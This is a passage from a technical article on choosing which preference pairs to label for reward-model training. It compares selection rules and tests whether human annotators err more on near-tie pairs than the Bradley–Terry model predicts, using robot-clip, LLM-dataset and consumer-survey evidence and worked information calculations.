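For a pair already known to be a tie, every plausible θ predicts 50%, so both of BALD's entropy terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero. For an unexplored pair with m̂ = 0, some values of θ predict 95% for the first response and others 5%. The first term is still 1 bit, but the second is much lower, so the gain is large. When s is small, the gain is about ½ w(m̂) s² in natural units, which ranks pairs in the same order as the D-optimal score. Like that score, BALD therefore moderately favors near-ties and tends to pass over similar pairs.

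*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) compared BALD with random choice, rules that use only BALD's first term, and committees of models that vote. BALD needed the fewest labels on average to reach a given accuracy. The three preference tasks were converted from regression datasets, so they only weakly test how a rule copes with human judgements.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) approximates the distribution over θ with several small networks on top of a frozen language model. It notes that an earlier attempt to use BALD with language models did no better than random choice, and attributes part of the problem to batches. BALD scores each pair separately, so a batch fills up with redundant pairs. The paper's method adds a term that favours prompts far from those already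 chosen. On two datasets of human preferences, the method needed 33% and 68% fewer labels than random selection. The added term depends only on the prompt, so it neither favours nor avoids near-ties.

### Getting the sign of every margin right

Zhao and Jun seek near-ties because they want a reward model that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, ranks the better response first in every pair of the pool. An estimated margin of 4 ± 2 is precise enough for this, because the whole interval lies above zero. An estimate of 0.1 ± 0.5 has a much narrower interval, but it includes zero, so the model could still be ranking the wrong response first.

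The sign is settled once the error in the estimate is smaller than the margin itself. Their design therefore divides the labels among the pairs so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

s / |m|.

A G-optimal design minimises the largest s alone. Dividing s by the margin gives near-ties the most weight. Because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, halving a margin quadruples the labels needed to determine its sign. Annotators don't have to label the near-tie itself, since labels on other pairs that share its features also narrow its interval.

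The formula depends on the true θ, which is unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. It first collects a G-optimal set of labels to get a rough estimate. It then sets a threshold of 1, halves it in each round, and stops trying to settle any pair whose estimated margin exceeds the threshold. Finally, it collects a new label for every query made in these rounds, because the statistical guarantee fails if earlier labels influenced which pairs went into the final fit.

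Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any method needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the main term in the label count for their own method is within a factor of 1/(8w(B)) of this bound, where B is the largest margin in the pool. The factor is 1.2 for B = 2, 7 for B = 4 and about 51 for B = 6, so the guarantee is strong only if no pair in the pool is very lopsided.

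Their second method is simpler. Each pair has a confidence interval of m̂ ± D, where D is a multiple of s, and the rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink most before it excluded zero. This amount equals

D − |m̂|.

A wide interval raises the score and a large estimated margin lowers it.

To show the benefit, Zhao and Jun construct a pool of d pairs, each of which isolates one feature. The margins are all 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. Determining the sign of a margin m takes about 1/m² labels, so the near-tie needs about 1/ε² and the others about one each. A rule that always labels the pair with the largest s labels all pairs almost equally often, so it gives every pair about 1/ε² labels, for a total of roughly d/ε². The D − |m̂| rule stops labelling each pair once its sign is clear and needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants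 and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

In this example, the largest-s rule gives the near-tie slightly fewer labels than the other pairs, even though it uses the weighted matrix H. A label near a tie carries more information, so the near-tie needs fewer labels to reach the same s. A rule with a margin-dependent weight in its formula therefore does not necessarily seek near-ties.

The number of labels saved depends on the goal. Half of the 200 labels go to a single pair in which the better response wins 52.5% of the time. At ε = 0.01, that pair alone would take about 10,000 labels, and ranking it wrongly would lose only 0.01 units of reward. Zhao and Jun assume that no margin is exactly zero, because no number of labels would settle the sign of an exact tie. They defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just identify the best one.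 They report gains over other rules on real preference data, but leave open how much the accuracy they target ultimately improves the language model.

### Four pairs compared

Suppose the pool holds four pairs, and the uncertainty about each pair's margin follows a normal distribution with mean m̂ and standard deviation s. The table shows how each rule scores the pairs, with D = 2s for Zhao and Jun's rule. Every rule picks the pair with the highest score except the smallest-margin rule, which picks the pair with the lowest.

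| Pair | m̂ | s | Smallest margin | Disagreement (variance of probability) | Information gain (bits) | Zhao and Jun, 2s − \|m̂\| | Chance that the true margin is within 0.5 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | **0** | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.2 | Over 99% |
| B | 0 | 2 | **0** | **0.099** | **0.33** | **4** | 20% |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 14% |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0 | 3% |

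The smallest-margin rule gives A and B the same score, so it picks one at random. If B's estimate were 0.01 instead of 0, the rule would pick A, a known tie with almost nothing left to learn.

Information gain selects B. The labels of A and B each have 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the true θ would leave A's label with 0.998 bits but B's with only 0.67, so B's label provides 0.33 bits of information about θ. D ranks second, ahead of C, despite its estimated margin of 4, because knowing θ would remove 0.11 of its label's 0.36 bits.

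Zhao and Jun's rule also picks B, whose interval of ±4 would have to shrink most to exclude zero. C comes second and D last, because D's interval from 0 to 8 already just excludes negative margins. This order depends on the multiple of s that sets the interval's width. With 100 distinct labelled pairs and 95% confidence, the formula in their theory gives a multiple of about 6.9 instead of 2. D then comes second and A last, so with intervals this wide the rule behaves much like one that picks the largest s.

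B has an estimated margin of zero, but there is only a 20% chance that its true margin is within 0.5 of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would pick the better response about 78% of the time on average for B, compared with 52% for A. A rule that favours *uncertain* estimated ties therefore sends annotators many pairs that have a clear winner.

The rules differ more after some labels have been collected. Suppose B is a tie, its estimate stays at zero, and labels on one pair give no information about the others. Each label at a margin of zero adds 0.25 to 1/s². After about five labels, B's information gain falls below D's, and the information-gain rule switches to another pair. Zhao and Jun's rule, with D = 2s, would collect about 63 labels on B before switching to C. The smallest-margin rule would keep choosing B indefinitely, because more labels don't change B's score.

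### How strongly each rule pulls toward near-ties

The first premise, that selection rules favour near-ties, holds for some rules but not others. If a rule favours near-ties, it matters whether it also picks known ties and similar pairs, whose labels are of little use even without excess noise.

| Rule | Score | Pull toward near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal design without weights | Σ z zᵀ | None. Favours large feature differences, which often bring large margins |
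| Largest uncertainty | s | None. Can give near-ties slightly fewer labels |
| Weighted D-optimal design | w(m̂)s² | Moderate. Favours near-ties with large feature differences and passes over similar pairs |
| Smallest estimated margin | \|m̂\|, lowest first | Strongest. Includes known ties and similar pairs |
| Disagreement, counted by votes | Variance of predicted winners | Strong. Includes known ties |
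| Disagreement in probability | About w(m̂)²s² | Strong between equally uncertain pairs, but passes over known ties |
| InfoMax | Width of the interval on the choice probability | Strong between equally uncertain pairs, but passes over known ties |
| Information gain (BALD) | About ½ w(m̂)s² | Moderate. Fades within a few labels on a true tie |
| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | D − \|m̂\| | Strong by design. Persists on a true tie long after information gain has moved on |
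| Mu and colleagues' rule | (1 + return difference)(1 + disagreement) | Weaker than disagreement alone |
| Largest estimated margin | \|m̂\|, highest first | Away from near-ties |

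## Whether people err more on near-ties than the Bradley–Terry model predicts

Several selection rules send annotators many near-ties, so the quality of the labels on those pairs matters. The Bradley–Terry model already predicts an error rate of 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 12% at a margin of 2. The second premise requires people to make more errors than this.

### What the choice curve would look like

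The prediction is easiest to check on the log-odds scale. If annotators pick the better response with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model says that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = βm.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds plotted against the margin form a straight line through the origin with slope β. The constant-noise assumption is that one slope fits every pair and annotator. If the second premise is true, the curve is flatter near the origin than further out.

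Other departures bend the line differently. The table gives the chance that annotators pick the better response under six hypothetical conditions.

| What annotators do | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Have β = 0.5 on every pair | 56% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| Answer 20% of pairs at random, whatever the margin | 60% | 68% | 80% | 89% |
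| Differ in care: half have β = 0.5, half have β = 1.5 | 62% | 72% | 84% | 94% |
| Favour longer responses by one unit of reward, where the better response is the longer one half the time | 60% | 69% | 84% | 97% |
| Have β = 0.5 below a margin of 1.5 and β = 1 above it | 56% | 62% | 88% | 98% |

Halving β everywhere only changes the units of reward, so the model still fits. Random answers raise the error rate more on clear pairs than on near-ties, adding 9 points at a margin of 4 but only 2 points at 0.5. Pooled labels from annotators who differ in care show the same pattern, with error rates slightly higher than the model predicts near a tie and noticeably higher at wide margins. Even common carelessness is therefore weak support for the second premise.

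The last row shows the premise alone, and the length bias produces nearly the same pattern. With the length bias, dividing the log-odds by the margin gives an effective β of 0.79 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.90 at a margin of 4, although each annotator's randomness is constant. The same thing happens whenever annotators care about something the measured reward leaves out. A study can therefore find excess error near ties either because people are less careful there or because it measured the wrong reward.

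Drawing the curve requires margins that don't come from the same labels, and many labels at small margins, where the competing predictions are close together. At a margin of 0.5, β = 1 predicts 62% and β = 0.5 predicts 56%. Telling these apart takes about 500 labels at that margin, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Robot clips with a known reward

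In simulated robot tasks, a programmer writes the reward, so the difference in quality between two clips can be measured independently of human labels. Mu and colleagues used this to test the claim behind their selection rule. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second video clips and chose the one that better met the task instructions. Their choices agreed with the true returns less often when the difference in return was smaller.

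This is the most direct human evidence on the question, but the Bradley–Terry model also predicts a decline. Mu and colleagues don't fit a choice curve, so they can't say whether the decline was steeper than the model predicts. As a rough check, one could use their data to estimate β from the pairs with large return differences, then see whether the fitted model overpredicts the match rate on the close ones.

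The check would be rough because the labellers judged only 60 pairs at each return difference. If the true match rate is 62%, a sample of 60 will often land between 50% and 74%, a range that includes both predictions at a margin of 0.5. The labellers also wrote the paper. They knew the tasks well, so their error rates may be lower than those of hired annotators, and they knew what the experiment was meant to show.

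The instructions told labellers to judge the walking robot first on whether it stood upright and to use speed only to break ties. For the four-legged robot's walking task, if the robot moved at the same speed in both clips, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre was higher off the ground. The true return, a sum of rewards over 50 time steps, need not rank two close clips in the same order as these rules. Following the instructions perfectly could therefore also lead a labeller to disagree with the return, mostly on close pairs, as the length bias does in the table.

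In a second experiment, Mu and colleagues had people label pairs chosen by four different methods, with 20 labels in each of three runs per method. Labels matched the true return most often for the pairs from their own method. Since that method favours larger differences in return, the Bradley–Terry model predicts this result too. The rest of the paper uses a simulated annotator that guesses at random whenever two returns are closer than a cutoff, which is a much stronger assumption than either experiment supports.

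### Disagreement in language-model datasets

Chatbot answers have no programmed reward to check labels against, so most of the evidence about them concerns how often labels conflict. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a study of how companies can monitor annotators, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Such rates are compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, because annotators who follow it exactly would choose the worse response 20% of the time if every pair had a margin of about 1.4.

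How much label conflict to expect depends on how many near-ties a dataset contains. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates the preference probability of each pair in four datasets, in some cases by calibrating a public reward model. People have no clear preference on most pairs in PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, but a clear one on most pairs in Skywork. An agreement rate that would be alarmingly low in Skywork could therefore be normal in PKU.

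Some annotators grade their preferences as "slightly better" or "significantly better", which might help sort pairs by margin. But if a reward model predicted the winner less often on the "slightly better" pairs, that wouldn't show that people err more on near-ties than Bradley–Terry predicts. Under Bradley–Terry, even a perfect reward model would be right only 62% of the time at a margin of 0.5, so its accuracy has to fall as preferences weaken. A real model also makes its own mistakes, probably more of them on close pairs, and its accuracy combines both effects. Agreement between annotators isn't affected by the model's mistakes but, as in the HelpSteer3 audit, can't separate a small reward gap from a noisy judgement.

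Near-ties also make bad labels hard to catch. Suppose a company checks whether an annotator is answering at random by comparing the annotator's labels with a careful expert's. A random annotator matches the expert half the time on any pair. At a margin of 0.5, a careful annotator matches the expert only 53% of the time, so the company would need about 2,200 comparisons to tell a careful annotator from a random one. It would need about 170 at a margin of 1, and six at a margin of 4.

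Real annotators are careless on only some pairs, which makes their carelessness harder to detect. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, even an inspector who knew the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 labels from each annotator to detect it in the three datasets with many unclear pairs. For the same reason, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking annotators with questions that look ordinary but have a nearly certain answer. In its experiments with paid annotators, such questions revealed careless work better than standard attention checks did. Quality control therefore mostly tests labels on clear pairs, and it can pass an annotator who labels near-ties poorly.

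The two papers describe carelessness in different ways. In one model, an annotator judges a fixed share of pairs properly and labels the rest by coin flip. The *Golden Questions* paper also gives a version in which each annotator has a personal β between 0 and 1. At a margin of 1, an annotator with β = 0.5 and one who flips a coin on 47% of pairs both pick the better response 62% of the time. At a margin of 4, the first picks it 88% of the time and the second 76%. Labels on clear pairs can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of carelessness, but neither model allows carelessness to depend on how close the pair is.

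### Ratings and choices from the same people

Asking annotators for ratings as well as choices is another way to get a separate margin. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both from 15 experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three styles. The experts rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They also compared pairs of the paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed, producing 45,900 comparisons.

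The experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, which would favour the comparisons, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

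These averages don't show how people choose on close pairs, but the same data could. One could sort the 45,900 comparisons by the gap in average rating and plot the log-odds that the higher-rated painting wins. The ratings would have to come from the other four experts, so that the gap is independent of the choice. The averaged ratings would still contain noise, which would lower the apparent β and could bend the curve slightly, as an unmeasured preference does. Ratings and comparisons may also measure different things. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same annotators' ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial share of items.

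They convert the comparisons into scores using both Elo ratings and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, and the two sets of scores are nearly identical. But both methods assume that the chance of winning follows a logistic curve in the quality gap, so this agreement is not evidence that the experts' choices follow that curve.

### Asking the same person twice

Having the same person label a pair twice separates that person's own randomness from differences in taste between people. If all the randomness is within each person and follows the Bradley–Terry model, the two labels agree 50% of the time at a margin of 0, 61% at 1, 79% at 2 and 96% at 4. If each person has a fixed preference and only tastes differ, the two labels always agree, even on a pair that splits the population evenly.

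*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes such repeats as a cheap check on annotators. A careful annotator in its model repeats an answer with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the same for every pair, and a careless one repeats it half the time. If η is the share of pairs that the annotator labels carefully, the overall repeat rate is

½ + ½η(1 − δ).

An annotator who repeats 90.5% of answers might be careful on 90% of pairs with δ = 0.1, or on 81% with δ = 0. Repeated questions therefore can't distinguish inattention from honest indecision unless δ is known from another source. The paper assumes that δ is small. If much of the randomness on near-ties comes from variation within each person, δ should be large on those pairs and small on clear ones, and careful annotators who receive many near-ties would fail the check more often.

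Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles twice choose the same option about 75–85% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts repeat rates in this range if every pair has a margin between about 1.8 and 2.4. An average over many pairs can't show whether the repeat rate falls faster than the model predicts as the options get closer, but repeat rates grouped by an independent measure of the margin could.

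### Evenly matched options in consumer surveys

Market researchers faced this question decades before anyone trained chatbots on preferences. In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between products described by a few attributes, and a logistic model estimates how much they value each attribute. The designer decides which products to show together, and a design has *utility balance* when those products are evenly matched, or near-ties.

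Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, argued for utility-balanced designs. Earlier designers had assumed that every attribute was worth nothing, which gives all pairs the same weight. Huber and Zwerina showed that even a reasonable guess at the values lets a designer build more balanced questions, which cut the number of respondents needed by 10–50%. The gain was smaller but still substantial when the guess was badly wrong.

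In one of their examples, a design with 11 balanced pairs out of 15 was 33% more efficient than a standard design with none. That figure comes from a formula that assumes the same noise in every question, so it shows how much balance helps if the assumption holds. The simulations of optimal design for language models depend on the same assumption.

Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, ran 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and the size of the differences between attribute levels. People answered less consistently when the design was more statistically efficient. This held regardless of the number of attributes and remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences in taste.

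This is evidence against constant noise, but not clearly about near-ties. The experiments varied the attributes, so the options in an efficient design may have been hard to compare because they differed in many ways, not because they were equally good. In the linear model, the noise may grow with the length of z and not depend on m at all. That would still matter for active selection, because the near-ties that weighted designs favour, such as the memoir and the statistical essay, would be especially hard to judge.

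In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) reanalysed a survey about laptop bags, described by nine features and a price. Eighty respondents answered balanced questions, in which a commercial program used each person's earlier answers to pair bags of nearly equal estimated value. Another 88 answered a fixed set of questions that ignored balance. The estimated response error was 16% larger for the balanced questions, a difference significant at the 1% level.

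If a 16% wider spread of error also applied to choices between chatbot answers, β would fall from 1 to about 0.86. Annotators would then pick the better response 70% of the time at a margin of 1, instead of 73%. The difference would be small, though Hauser and Toubia warn that their method may have understated the error in the balanced questions.

The result may not carry over to plain choices, because respondents used a graded scale to say how much they preferred one bag. Hauser and Toubia cite an earlier finding that people tend to use the whole scale even when the bags are almost equal in value. This tendency would count as error on a graded question but could not occur in a plain choice.

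Other researchers in the same field expected balanced questions to produce better answers. Hauser and Toubia cite one suggestion that people find hard comparisons more interesting, and another that people spend longer on them and so make fewer errors. If so, β would be higher near ties and the second premise would be backwards. The laptop survey does not support this view for graded questions, since its balanced questions had the larger error. For plain choices, it remains unclear whether β is higher or lower near ties.

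### Errors that selection creates

Balanced questions can also produce biased estimates even when people's answers contain no unusual errors. Hauser and Toubia trace this to the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to be the one who overestimated the prize. A program that looks for the most evenly matched pair tends to pick pairs that look evenly matched because of errors in its own estimates.

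The simplest case has two features. Suppose the first is worth 2 and the second 1, and every graded answer has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program first asks how much better a product with only the first feature is than one with only the second. The correct answer is 1. The program then asks directly about whichever feature now looks less valuable, because that question is more balanced.

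1. About 84% of the time, the second feature looks less valuable, as it should. The program asks about it and adds the first answer to get the value of the first feature. Since the program reaches this step only when the first error was above −1, that error averages +0.29, and the first feature's estimate is too high by the same amount.
2. The other 16% of the time, an error below −1 makes the first feature look less valuable. The program asks about that one and subtracts the first answer to get the value of the second feature. The error averages −1.53, so the second feature's estimate is too high by 1.53.

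Averaged over both cases, each estimate is too high by about 0.24. This is 12% of the first feature's value but 24% of the second's, so the less important feature appears relatively more important than it is. The noise is constant and unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from using an answer to choose the next question and then including both answers in the estimate.

In a larger simulation with 1,000 respondents and features worth 10 to 100, the program overestimated the least valuable feature by 18% and the most valuable by about 12%. When Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, the bias disappeared. Zhao and Jun guard against a similar problem by collecting fresh labels for their final fit.

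Graded answers also remove the statistical reason for seeking near-ties, because a graded answer with constant error is equally informative at any margin. Exact ties still provide no information about the overall scale of people's preferences. In simulations like the one above, the program's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design.

Choice questions fared better. Hauser and Toubia compared the estimates from one adaptive method for choice questions with known values. Its bias was not significantly different from that of fixed questions, and its efficiency was 3% higher. This is reassuring for reward models trained on choices, although it covers only one method and simulated answers.

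The winner's curse also complicates any test of the second premise that takes its margins from a reward model during active selection. Pairs chosen because their estimated margin is near zero tend to have true margins larger than the estimate, like pair B in the earlier comparison of selection rules. A team that compared the labels on these pairs with the model's even-odds prediction would conclude that people are *more* reliable on near-ties than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and could miss real excess noise.

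### How far the constant-noise assumption has been tested

The assumption covers both annotators and pairs. Few researchers defend the part about annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* and the *Golden Questions* paper model each annotator with a separate level of care, and companies that audit their annotators also assume that care varies. But differences in care mostly cause errors on clear pairs, so they give little reason to worry about near-ties.

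Researchers usually keep the claim about pairs even when they relax the other one. *How Humans Help LLMs* keeps the rate of careless answers the same for every pair. Chen and Liu fix the value of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which lets them estimate the size of a person's response error together with the person's preferences, but they still assume that the error is independent of the options. They cite an older model of gambles by Buschena and Zilberman in which the spread of the error varies between decisions. They test their own method on a simulated decision-maker.

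The surveys give some reason to doubt that noise is the same for every pair. Louviere and colleagues found less consistent answers in more efficient designs, and Hauser and Toubia found a modest increase in error on graded questions about evenly matched products. For choices between chatbot answers or robot clips, the human data above doesn't show whether the choice curve flattens near zero or stays straight. A labelling study could answer this for simulated robots with about 500 labels at each of a few small margins, if its instructions matched the programmed reward.

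## How each kind of noise changes the value of a near-tie label

The human data do not establish which choice curve people follow on close pairs. But each candidate curve has definite consequences for the third premise, that the same money buys more on pairs with larger margins.

### The value of a label under any choice curve

Let P(m) be the probability that an annotator picks the first response at margin m, and let P′(m) be the slope of that curve. As before, the information in a label is the squared slope divided by the variance of the answer, a rule that *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives for a large family of statistical models:

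I = P′(m)² / [P(m)(1 − P(m))] × z zᵀ.

For the Bradley–Terry curve, the fraction is the weight σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). If z has the same length for every pair, how much a label is worth depends only on this fraction, so the fraction can serve as the label's *value*.

At an exact tie, annotators who don't lean towards either side pick each response half the time. The denominator, P(1 − P), is then 0.25 and the value is 4P′(0)², so excess noise can lower the value of a tie only by flattening the curve there. If the curve is half as steep at the tie as the Bradley–Terry curve, the label has a quarter of the value it would have under Bradley–Terry.

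The formula uses only the average choice probability at each margin, so some kinds of label error don't reduce a label's value. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) studies annotators who sort items into two overlapping classes and pick each class with the probability that the item belongs to it. In the paper's simulation, 24% of the labels were wrong, mostly near the boundary between the classes. A classifier fitted to such labels is, on average, exactly as accurate as one fitted to the correct labels. These errors are the counterpart of expected noise. If the annotators' probabilities scatter around the right ones from item to item, using one label per item still doesn't reduce accuracy, but repeated labels on the same item add less.

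The table gives the value of a label under the Bradley–Terry model and under four departures from it.

| Noise in the labels | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model only | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 10% of labels flipped at every margin | 0.160 | 0.147 | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Scale β = 0.5 below a margin of 1.5, and 1 above it | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
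| Flip rate of ½e^(−\|m\|), so that ties are guesses | 0 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.026 |
| Lean of 0.4e^(−\|m\|) towards the response shown first, in random order | 0.231 | 0.236 | 0.199 | 0.105 | 0.018 |

### Flips at the same rate on every pair

Suppose a share ε of labels comes out the wrong way round, whatever the margin. The choice curve is then

P(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m),

which runs from ε to 1 − ε instead of from 0 to 1. An annotator who answers 20% of pairs by coin flip produces the curve with ε = 0.1. Song, Dai and Raskutti (2019), in *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels*, show that logistic regression with fixed flip rates is still a generalized linear model, so the information formula applies directly. Educational testing uses a curve of the same shape. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person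 Abilities* describes a test model with a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for careless slips by able people.

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.1, a label on a tie keeps 64% of its noise-free value, compared with 58% at a margin of 1, 43% at a margin of 2 and 11% at a margin of 4. The loss grows with the margin because a clear pair is informative mainly in the rare cases where the worse response wins, and flips add false wins. At a margin of 4, the worse response wins 1.8% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model without flips and 11.4% with them, and about 86% of those 11.4% are flipped labels. At a margin of 0.5, flipped labels make up only about 15% of the worse response's wins.

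With flips, it takes 3.6 labels at a margin of 2 to match one label on a tie, up from 2.4 without flips, and 81 labels at a margin of 4, up from 14. Smaller flip rates also reduce the value of wide-margin labels more than the value of labels on ties. The 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed amounts to ε = 0.05, which leaves a label on a tie with 81% of its flip-free value and a label at a margin of 4 with only 23%.

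Label flips also change the best margin when all pairs differ along one feature, as in the homework example. With ε = 0.1, the best margin falls from about 2.4 to about 1.8.

Uniform flips thus strengthen the case for labeling near-ties. If bad labels come mainly from annotators who are equally careless on every pair, the third premise is false.

### A lower scale on near-ties

If the scale is roughly constant at β around a margin m, the value of a label there is β²σ(βm)(1 − σ(βm)), which is β²/4 at a tie. Because β is squared, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the value of a tie from 0.25 to 0.063, about the same as a clean label at a margin of 2.6.

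A clean label at a margin of 2 is worth 0.105, so a tie is worth less than that when β is below about 0.65. It is unknown whether people's scale drops that far near ties. The laptop-bag survey that Hauser and Toubia reanalysed implies a β of about 0.86 on balanced questions. At that β, a tie would be worth 0.186, as much as a clean label at a margin of 1.1 and 1.8 times as much as one at a margin of 2.

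The drop in β also has to be limited to near-ties. If β is 0.5 on every pair, the value of a label at a margin of 2 falls to 0.049, below the 0.063 for a tie.

Even after a large drop in the scale β, a near-tie with a large feature difference is still much more informative to label than a pair of similar responses. At β = 0.5, a label on the two very different essays, with z = (3, −3), adds 0.56 to the information about the first parameter, about 225 times as much as a clean label on the two drafts that differ by one harmless word.

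The noise may instead grow with the feature difference z, which is one reading of the survey experiments by Louviere and colleagues. If β were inversely proportional to the length of z, doubling z would quadruple z zᵀ and divide β² by four, so choosing very different responses would bring no gain on ties. A weighted design would then lose its reason to choose the memoir and the statistical essay over a tie between more similar answers.

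### Guessing on ties

Annotators might label clear pairs correctly and guess when they can't see a difference. One way to model this is a flip rate of ½e^(−|m|), where m is the margin between the two responses. The rate is 50% at a tie, 18% at a margin of 1 and 7% at a margin of 2.

A label on a tie then has no value. The votes split evenly, as under the Bradley–Terry model, but small changes in the margin no longer change the split, because the curve is flat at a margin of zero. The value rises with the margin to a peak of about 0.196 near m = 1.2, then falls to 0.143 at m = 2. The third premise holds here, in the sense that labels on pairs with margins around 1 or 2 are much more valuable than labels on near-ties.

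At margins of 2 and 4, the labels are more informative than clean ones, even though more of them are wrong. As the margin grows, the better response wins more often both because its advantage is larger and because annotators guess less, so the choice probability changes faster than under the Bradley–Terry model. Using this extra information requires fitting the correct curve.

Guessing is especially harmful to a rule that tries to determine the sign of every margin, like Zhao and Jun's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins 52.5% of the time at a margin of 0.1, and it takes about 400 labels to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, the size of its lead over 50%. With guessing, it wins 50.24% of the time, and reducing the standard error to the size of that smaller lead takes about 44,000 labels. Labels on other pairs with the same features may be the only practical way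 to rank such a pair.

When annotators guess on only some ties, the labels keep some value. If the flip rate at a tie is ε₀ and falls smoothly as the margin grows, the value at the tie is (1 − 2ε₀)²/4, the same as with a scale of β = 1 − 2ε₀. This is below the 0.105 of a clean label at a margin of 2 when ε₀ exceeds about 18%, that is, when annotators guess on more than about 35% of ties. Mu and colleagues simulate an annotator who guesses on every pair whose returns differ by less than a cutoff. Labels inside the cutoff have no value by construction, so this kind of simulation assumes the third premise.

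### A bias that decides close calls

Annotators could instead break ties with a consistent preference for something other than the reward. Suppose they lean towards the longer response, and the lean fades as the difference in quality grows. If m is the longer response's advantage in reward, let the log-odds of choosing it be

m + 0.4e^(−|m|).

| Advantage of the longer response, m | Chance that it wins, Bradley–Terry model | Chance that it wins, with the lean |
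|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 12% |
| −1 | 27% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 44% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% |

At a margin of m = −0.2, the shorter response is better, but 53% of annotators choose the longer one. Most annotators also choose the worse response at every other margin between about −0.3 and 0. At m = −0.2, the majority of 100 labels is wrong about 74% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 labels about 98% of the time. Without the annotators' lean toward longer responses, the majority of 100 labels would be wrong only about 16% of the time.

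Fisher information does not reflect this problem. At m = −0.2 the formula gives 0.44, higher than any label can have under the Bradley–Terry model, because the lean makes the curve steeper on that side of zero. This value describes how precisely the labels determine the margin when the lean is known exactly. Otherwise, the estimate of the margin is precise but biased.

The *variance* of an estimate is how much it would change if someone collected the labels again, and it shrinks as the number of labels grows. The *bias* is the gap between the true value and the value the estimate approaches as labels are added, and more labels of the same kind do not reduce it. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a small bias hardly matters in a small dataset but makes up most of the error in a large one.

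Showing responses in random order can turn some biases into noise. If annotators favor the response they see first by the same amount, shuffling makes this bias help each response equally often. Votes on a tie then split evenly again, and the label's value is 0.231, only slightly below 0.250. Shuffling does not remove a bias towards longer responses, because length does not depend on position.

Bias can reverse the preferred answer near ties, but this supports the third premise only if the bias fades on clear pairs. A constant bias of one unit of reward towards longer answers shifts the log-odds by one unit at every margin. Annotators then still favour the better answer in clear pairs, but the estimated margins are as wrong as those of near-ties, so labelling clear pairs does not remove the bias from the reward model.

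### Fitting the plain Bradley–Terry model to noisy labels

The values in the first table assume that the reward model uses the correct choice curve, but teams usually fit the plain Bradley–Terry model, whatever noise the labels contain. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) cites earlier findings that ignoring errors in the recorded answers severely biases logistic regression estimates.

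The size of the bias depends on the margin. If 10% of labels are flipped and a pair collects many labels, the fitted margin approaches the log-odds of the observed votes. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry weight at the fitted margin, which is the value a selection rule would assign to the next label.

| True margin | Chance that the better response wins, with flips | Fitted margin | Share of the true margin | True value of a label | Value assigned by the Bradley–Terry model |
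|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.40 | 79% | 0.147 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.78 | 78% | 0.115 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.42 | 71% | 0.045 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 89% | 2.05 | 51% | 0.002 | 0.101 |

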